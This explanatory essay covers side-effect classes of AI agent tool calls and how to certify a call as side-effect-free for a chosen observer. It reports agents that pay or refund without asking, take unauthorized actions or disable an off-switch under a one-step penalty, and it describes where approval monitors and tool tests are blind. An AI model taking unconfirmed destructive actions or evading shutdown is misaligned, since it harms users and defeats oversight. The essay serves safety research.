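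| Type | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments alone | work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | list emails | Don't repeat it unless something has been written since |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | move a calendar event | Read the current state first |
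| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | send an email, delete an event | Ask the user first |

MCP's `readOnlyHint` combines the first two types. Separating them tells an agent which answers it can always reuse: a pure tool's answer stays valid, unlike the one from `count_unread()`. (EffectWorld also classes a tool that returns the current date as pure. This works in a simulation with a fixed date, but a real clock would give a different answer after midnight.)

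A verifier program checks a run by replaying the agent's calls from a fresh copy of the starting state. The run is safe if the user confirmed every destructive call, the agent repeated no non-idempotent write, and it read the relevant data before every write. To succeed, the run must also reach the goal, give the right facts in the answer and change nothing else. The verifier needs no human or model to judge the run, but it relies on the tools' declarations being accurate. That assumption is safer here than it would be for tools from strangers, because the simulation's designers wrote both the tools and their declarations.

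The researchers used runs from EffectWorld, together with public examples of tool use, to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The EffectWorld runs used only office tools, and one of the tests used an online shop with tools that never appeared in training:

| Test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of office task | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Office tasks with new kinds of request and distracting tools | 51.7% | 81.5% |
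| Online shop | 74.4% | 82.6% |

The model became more successful at the shopping tasks, but the number of times it paid, cancelled or requested a refund without asking rose from 7 to 24 across 547 tasks. On the familiar office tasks, by contrast, the untrained model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls, and an earlier trained version made none.

The likely reason is that the model had learned to ask before using tools with particular names. It never saw the effect types, because the researchers showed it only each tool's name, description and parameters. They then trained another version with the effect types written into the tool descriptions and some tools renamed. That version made 19 unconfirmed calls in the shop, too small an improvement to rule out chance. An accurate label may therefore do little if the model has not learned to act on it, which is a reason to have software outside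 the model enforce the rule.

### Why sending an email counts as destructive

EffectWorld classes sending an email as "destructive" because the recipients have read it, even though the call only adds a message to the simulated mailbox. It distinguishes "write" from "destructive" by a call's consequences for people, which makes the recipient an observer in the definition.

The notation from earlier sections can express this. Call $c$ is reversible for observer $P$ if, from every state $s$, the caller has some later action $u$ with

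$$u(c(s)) \sim_P s.$$

A call that is reversible for one observer is reversible for every coarser one, by the same argument as for side-effect freedom. Deleting a sent message reverses the sending for someone who sees only the sender's folder of sent messages, but the sender can't reverse it for a recipient who remembers reading the message. Someone who sees the sender's whole mailbox may also learn of the message later, when a reply arrives.

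Trofimov and Novikov illustrate the same problem with an agent's offer to a supplier. If the supplier acts on the offer before the agent withdraws it, withdrawing it does not undo what the supplier did. They conclude that the only reliable protection is to control who can see an effect before it is final, and the MCP hints have no field for this.

Once recipients count as observers, it is hard to decide which writes are irreversible. EffectWorld classes creating a calendar event as an ordinary write, although some of its tasks involve inviting people to meetings. With a real calendar, an invited colleague might see the invitation and cancel other plans before anyone corrected it. Waghmare and Sufi classify such calls by convention. They class a call as irreversible if its purpose is to deliver something to outsiders. If the call changes data and outsiders are only notified, they class it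 by whether the agent can restore the data. A calendar invitation fits both descriptions, because it changes the calendar and is also meant to reach the person invited.

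## Choosing the observer when certifying a tool call

A developer who labels a tool "read-only" in effect certifies it for people who will never see its code. The certificate means little until the developer decides which observer must be unable to detect side effects. The five natural candidates are the agent that makes the call, the user it works for, other users of the same service, the service's operator together with outsiders who learn of the call, and an observer who sees everything.

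### Five calls that look like reading

Five calls help to separate the candidates:

- **Cached lookup:** the agent asks for an exchange rate, and the server keeps the answer for the next caller.
- **Opening a message:** the agent calls `read_message(7)`, which clears the unread flag.
- **Paid query:** the agent searches a database under a subscription that gives the user's team 100 searches a month.
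- **Profile view:** the agent opens somebody's page on a site that tells its members who has looked at them.
- **Revealing fetch:** a retailer secretly plans to open a shop in a town. Its agent fetches the local prices from a competitor's website, which logs the retailer's network address.

The table shows who could detect each call.

| Call | Agent | User | Other users | Operator and outsiders | Sees everything |
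|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached lookup | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Opening a message | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Paid query | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Profile view | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Revealing fetch | no | no | no | yes | yes |

In the second row, the agent has only the two original mailbox tools. It detects the paid query because the team runs out of searches one search earlier than it otherwise would.

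The table ignores response times. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists what different outsiders can typically see. A tool's provider sees the arguments and the time of each call. Someone watching the network sees the destination, timing and size, but encryption hides the arguments. Another customer on the same server may notice delays or changes in the cache's contents. A customer with a clock could therefore detect the cached lookup after all.

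The last row has a "no" for the user, even though the user will notice if the competitor responds by cutting its prices. The definition of side-effect freedom keeps all later actions the same in both histories, including the competitor's, so the price cut counts as a separate action. To catch this harm, the certifier has to count the competitor as an observer.

### The argument for counting everyone

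The case for the strongest observer has four premises:

1. Nobody should certify a call that may harm someone.
2. Harm may reach anyone, including people the certifier has never thought of.
3. A call can harm someone only by making a difference to something.
4. An observer who sees everything would detect any such difference.

It seems to follow that the certifier should require a call to be side-effect-free for this observer. The guarantee would then also cover every weaker observer, so the certifier would not have to predict whom the call might harm.

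Almost no call qualifies, since writing a log line is enough to fail. All five calls fail, and so does `peek_message(7)`, so the test can't distinguish peeking at a message from deleting it. An application that relied on the test would have to ask the user about nearly every call.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Premises 3 and 4 show that a call harms nobody if it makes no difference. They do not show that a call does harm if it makes a difference, which the certifier would need to justify rejecting it. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier paper on this point: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." A defender of the strongest observer could rightly reply that even a log line carries some risk, since thieves steal logs. But that is a reason to weigh the risk against the benefit of the call, which a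 yes-or-no test cannot do.

### The argument for counting only the caller

The opposite case starts from what programmers use such guarantees for:

1. A certificate should let the agent add, drop or move a call without affecting its work.
2. The agent's later steps depend only on what it can see.
3. If a call makes no difference to what the agent can see, the agent's work goes the same way with or without it.

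On this view, the certifier needs to consider only what the calling agent can observe with its own tools, so many useful calls can be certified as free of side effects. Observational purity uses the same reasoning, with the code outside a class as the observer.

However, four of the five calls pass, including the profile view and the revealing fetch, both of which may hurt people other than the agent. An agent with fewer tools can do more harm without failing the test. If its only tool were `delete_message`, and the tool always returned "done", the agent could empty the mailbox without detecting any side effect. The reasoning suits a cache inside a program because the program's results are usually all anyone cares about, but an agent acts for someone else, in systems that other people use.

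The agent's view is also not always enough for its own work. Two situations can look the same to the agent but require different next steps, as when the answer to a request is lost. What the agent sees also depends on its tools. Wang kept the task, the model and the failure fixed and changed only the interface. Adding a way to verify results reduced false claims about the outcome by 27.8 percentage points, averaged over three model families. A certificate for "the agent" is therefore incomplete unless it lists the agent's tools.

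Counting the user as an observer too catches `read_message(7)`, but users often check only whether the agent finished the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent took an unauthorized action, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of all runs and in 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous. The rates varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that finished about the same share of tasks, so a user who checked only the finished work could not have told which models took unauthorized actions more often.

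### Naming the parties with a stake

On a middle view, the certifier should list the parties who could gain or lose from the call and choose observers from that list. For `read_message(7)`, the list would include the mailbox owner, and the sender if the service sends read receipts. The mail provider sees the new log line but has no reason to object, because it built the log to record such calls.

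Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents that learn from rewards. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}[V_i(s')],$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward, $V_i(s')$ measures how well party $i$ can do from then on, $\alpha_i$ is the weight given to that party, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Another version replaces the sum with the outcome for whoever is worst off. In their simulated workshop, agents share a set of tools, so one that carries a tool around after it has finished with it may hold up the others.

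The main weakness of the middle view is that somebody has to choose the parties and their weights, and anyone left off the list has a weight of zero. A service may have an interest in leaving people out, for example if it makes money by notifying members of profile views. If the list is published, others can at least see who is missing.

The person with a stake may also be different from the observer the certificate should name. The revealing fetch harms the retailer only because the competitor can see the request, so checking what the retailer can see would miss the problem. For each party, the certifier has to ask what could harm them and whose knowledge or reaction would cause it.

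### Fitting the observer to the purpose

The answer also depends on what the certificate will permit:

| Purpose | What has to hold | Whose view matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Previewing a plan | If the user rejects the plan, nothing of it remains | The user and anyone who might react |
| Retrying a call | The second call adds nothing to the first | Anyone who would bear the duplicate |
| Running ahead of confirmation | A wrong guess leaves nothing that cannot be undone | Anyone the wrong call could affect |
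| Skipping approval | The user would have had no reason to refuse | The user and those the user answers for |
| Protecting privacy | The request reveals nothing it should not | Everyone who receives or can watch the request |

A call can be safe to retry but unsuitable for a preview. `read_message(7)` is one example, because the flag is already clear when the agent retries straight away. A profile view is another if the site lists each visitor only once. A paid query is unsuitable for both purposes, since each attempt uses up a search.

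Running ahead of confirmation means making a call before the system has confirmed that it is the right one. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) speeds up agents by guessing their tool calls. A model normally writes out a call piece by piece. SPECMEM drafts the call from a similar one in the user's history and has the model check the draft, which is quicker. A system could save more time by running the drafted call before the check finishes. But if the user paid Anna last week and now wants to pay Ben, running the draft early may send the money to Anna.

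SPECMEM therefore labels each tool as safe or unsafe to run early. A tool is unsafe if running it early could cause an effect that outsiders can see and nobody can undo. Song and colleagues point out that idempotence would be the wrong test, because deleting the wrong file is a loss even though deletion is idempotent.

They compared this rule with two others in simulated streams of 400 calls, using 14 tools labelled unsafe and 7 labelled safe:

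| Rule for running drafts early | Wrong irreversible calls | Early runs without such harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run every accepted draft | 124 | 255 |
| Run unsafe tools only if the draft closely matches the request | 40 | 244 |
| Never run unsafe tools early | 0 | 214 |

Close matching failed because an outdated draft can look almost exactly right. When Song and colleagues replayed calls from a public benchmark, some wrong drafts had similarity scores as high as 0.9995 out of 1. The zero in the last row follows from the rule's design, so the experiment mainly measures how many correct calls had to wait for the check, which was about 41 per stream. The rule also relies on correct labels, which the researchers wrote for this test.

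SPECMEM counts read-only tools as safe to run early, which is a reasonable rule if the concern is lost money or deleted files, but a poor one for privacy. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. To save time, an agent searches for tenant law, available apartments, eviction law and personal loans, then uses only the results on tenant law. The user never mentioned eviction or debt, but the search providers now have a record of the agent's guesses about both.

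To measure this leak, Mohammadi and colleagues compare what an observer records with what it would have recorded if the agent had made only the calls it ended up using. This is the removal test applied to the abandoned calls. In 30 tasks with fixed plans, a model playing the eavesdropper tried to identify a hidden sensitive topic from the provider's records:

| What the agent's software did | Topic identified |
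|---|---|
| Made no early calls | 44% |
| Made early calls freely | 97% |
| Made early calls only to read-only tools | 97% |
| Cleaned up its own record afterwards | 97% |
| Reworded sensitive arguments before sending | 53% |
| Used a local substitute for the outside service | 42% |

Only the measures that changed what the provider received made a difference, because the agent cannot remove a request once an observer outside the system has stored it.

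Privacy can also depend on what other users can observe. When Song and colleagues kept everyone's past calls in a single store, 14% to 68% of the drafts served to a user came from someone else's history. Giving each user a separate store prevents this leak with almost no loss of speed.

### Harms that nobody notices at first

Suppose message 9 arrives overnight and the agent deletes it before the owner wakes up. The owner never knew it existed, so nobody notices it is missing. A critic could conclude that observer-based definitions overlook the worst losses, the ones no one is in a position to complain about.

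The usual reply is that future observers count, and the definition already includes them because it covers every possible later action. If the owner opens the inbox in the morning, message 9 is there in one history and missing in the other. This difference counts even though the owner experiences only one history and can't compare the two.

This reply works for anyone on the certifier's list, for as long as the certificate covers what they see. It does not help an auditor who needs message 9 in five years if the certificate names only the owner or covers only one year. If the certifier includes every possible future observer, the test again rejects almost everything, because somebody might one day study the access log. The certifier therefore has to decide how far ahead to look. Legal record-keeping requirements give one natural limit, since they already state who may need the records and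 for how long.

### Visible effects that do not matter

Many visible effects are harmless, such as a change to an unread count that the owner can undo with a click. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to separate serious side effects from trivial ones by asking which options an action removes.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the state $s$ after the agent's action with the state $s'$ that would have resulted from doing nothing. Their measure is

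$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s', x) - R(s, x),\ 0\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. In the simplest version, $R(s, x)$ is 1 if the agent can still get from $s$ to $x$, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of states that the action has put out of reach.

In the mailbox, let message 7 be unread, read or deleted, and suppose the agent has no tool for restoring a flag or a message:

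| Call | States of message 7 still within reach | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| `peek_message(7)` | unread, read, deleted | 0 |
| `read_message(7)` | read, deleted | 1/3 |
| `delete_message(7)` | deleted | 2/3 |

If the agent gets a tool that marks messages as unread, the loss from reading falls to 0. The measure grades effects that the removal test would simply reject. Waghmare and Sufi also judge recovery by the means available to whoever acted.

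The measure still depends on the choice of observer. If the description of a state includes the length of the log, which never shrinks, then `peek_message(7)` makes every state with 41 log lines unreachable, so its loss is no longer 0.

Krakovna and colleagues also show why each action should be compared with doing nothing at that moment. In one of their simulated settings, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it, which can't be reversed. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the comparison is with never having acted, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with inaction at that step avoids both problems, much as the removal test deletes a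 single call. To catch delayed damage, they also compare how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing more.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states, an approach called attainable utility preservation. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\,\big|,$$

where $Q_i(s, a)$ is how well the agent could still do at goal $i$ after the action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. In small grid worlds, randomly chosen goals worked, and sometimes five were enough. The penalty also counts gains in ability. Otherwise an agent that expected people to switch it off could escape at no cost, since staying on would only increase what it could achieve. A version that looked just one step ahead nevertheless disabled its off-switch, because most of the effect came later.

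Neither measure removes the need to choose observers. A profile view leaves the agent able to do everything it could do before, so both measures give it a penalty of zero. The revealing fetch also passes, unless the measure includes the retailer's options, which had included opening the shop by surprise. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include other parties for this reason. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead extends the penalty to scores from any set of overseers. Its method makes the agent more cautious after bad outcomes and less cautious after good ones.

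Even reading can remove an option. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested this with stories about time travel. The agent may read some records and then go back once to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance needs a dragon's head that somebody may have left in a hall. The agent could go back and load the head onto the van. But if the agent first looks at a photo of the hall, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head there, and then the agent can no longer move it. Looking first reduces the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

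In 30 stories with such a trap, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of attempts and succeeded in 67%, while the best possible strategy succeeds in 91%. DeepSeek Flash read the record in 4%. A reminder under every record that reading could rule out some changes cut Sonnet's reading rate to 1%. The time-travel rule is artificial, but Zhang mentions real counterparts, such as a read receipt and a laboratory test that uses up its only sample. The removal test also catches these reads, because a later action works without the read and fails with it.

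### When outsiders react before the undo

Reversible effects aren't always safe to ignore, because an undo reaches only what the agent's own system controls. Trofimov and Novikov call it "phantom compensation" when an agent successfully reverses an action but a consequence survives, as when a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. Only the supplier could reverse what it did, and it may be unable to.

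Trofimov and Novikov distinguish this from a mix-up within the agent's own work. Suppose one branch of a plan reserves a meeting room, another sends invitations that name the room, and the agent then cancels the first branch. The invitations are wrong, but the agent's software sent them, so it could have recorded that they depended on the reservation and held them back. It has no such record of what a supplier decides. None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov reviewed controls outside reactions.

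Delaying the visible effect until the plan is final prevents the problem, but some tasks don't allow a delay. An agent that negotiates for a user can't find out how the other side will respond without making an offer. A certifier should therefore not assume that such an offer can be undone just because a "withdraw" tool exists.

### What the certifier can see

The certifier is an observer too, usually one who sees only part of the system. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, state the consequence for any mechanism that has to approve or block an agent's actions. Let $\pi_M(H)$ be the part of the history $H$ that mechanism $M$ can see. If $H$ breaks the rules, $H'$ obeys them, and

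$$\pi_M(H) = \pi_M(H'),$$

then $M$ has the same evidence in both cases and cannot reliably tell which to approve.

An agent investigating a breakdown might read a log that contains a secret key, summarize the log and post the summary in the team's chat. A filter that checks only the chat message may not detect that the summary draws on the key. The Cordon system records the source of each result, holds back outgoing messages and checks the whole task before releasing them. In 45 risky workflows, checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Holding messages back also prevents phantom compensation, because nobody can react to a message that has not been sent.

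The same limit applies to certifying a tool by testing it. One version of `peek_message` might return the text, and another might return the same text but also forward a copy to a stranger. A tester who sees only the returned text cannot tell them apart.

Testing can also change the tool. ProbeID is a program that checks whether a tool still behaves as it did when first approved, by comparing its answers to test inputs with stored ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, tried it on a counter that adds 1 at every call and returns the total, alongside an impostor that adds 2. They ran 30 trials of eight test calls each. When all the tests used the same running counter, earlier calls had already raised the total, so the genuine tool never matched its record and ProbeID left it unidentified in every trial. When each round of tests started with a fresh copy, ProbeID identified the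 genuine tool every time.

Fresh copies solve this problem only if the live tool behaves like the copy. The impostors in these trials did not check whether they were being tested, but a malicious one might.

Test results also go out of date. Over eleven weeks, the ProbeID team found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their answers under the same version number. Three were weather tools with legitimate updates, three gave differently worded error messages after a reinstallation, and one recommended different documentation. None of the changes looked malicious, but a certificate based on the old answers would have been wrong about all seven.

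### A certificate for `peek_message`

A usable certificate for the mailbox tool could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Deleting any `peek_message` call from a history changes nothing that the observer sees. |
| Observer | The mailbox owner, who sees every message and its unread flag and can use every control on the inbox page, but cannot see the log. |
| Permitted contexts | New mail may arrive, the owner may do anything the inbox page offers, and the agent may use `read_message`, `peek_message` and `count_unread`. The server handles one call at a time. Nobody runs `report`. |
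| Time span | The owner may watch for any length of time. The certificate lapses when the server's code, settings or tools change, and after 30 days in any case. |
| Assumptions | The call writes only to the log. The log has its own disk space. The owner does not measure response times. The provider does not tell the owner what the log shows or act on it in a way the owner could notice. |
| Evidence | A proof about a model of the server, a review of the code, and paired tests on fresh copies. |
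| Not covered | The mail provider, anyone watching the network, the company that hosts the model, and whatever the agent does with the text. |

The proof is the earlier unwinding argument for `peek_message` and the owner, except that two states now count as the same only if they contain the same messages with the same flags. The condition is stricter because this owner sees more than the number of unread messages.

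The proof is about a model of the server, and code review and testing connect that model to the real server. A reviewer checks that the code for `peek_message` writes nothing except the log line and that the inbox page never reads the log. A tester starts two fresh copies of the server, calls `peek_message` on one of them, performs the same sequence of owner actions on both and compares the pages. Any difference would refute the claim, while agreement only makes it more likely that the model is accurate.

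For the owner's mailbox, this certificate is enough to let an agent peek during a preview, retry a peek that timed out, or peek before confirmation. An application could also skip the approval dialog if it has other protection against instructions hidden in the message. Keeping the provider from learning which messages the agent reads requires a different certificate, which this tool could not qualify for.

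Suppose the provider later adds a line to the inbox page that shows when somebody last accessed the mailbox, so that owners can spot intruders. The owner can now detect every call to `peek_message`, so the certificate no longer holds, even though the code of `peek_message` hasn't changed.
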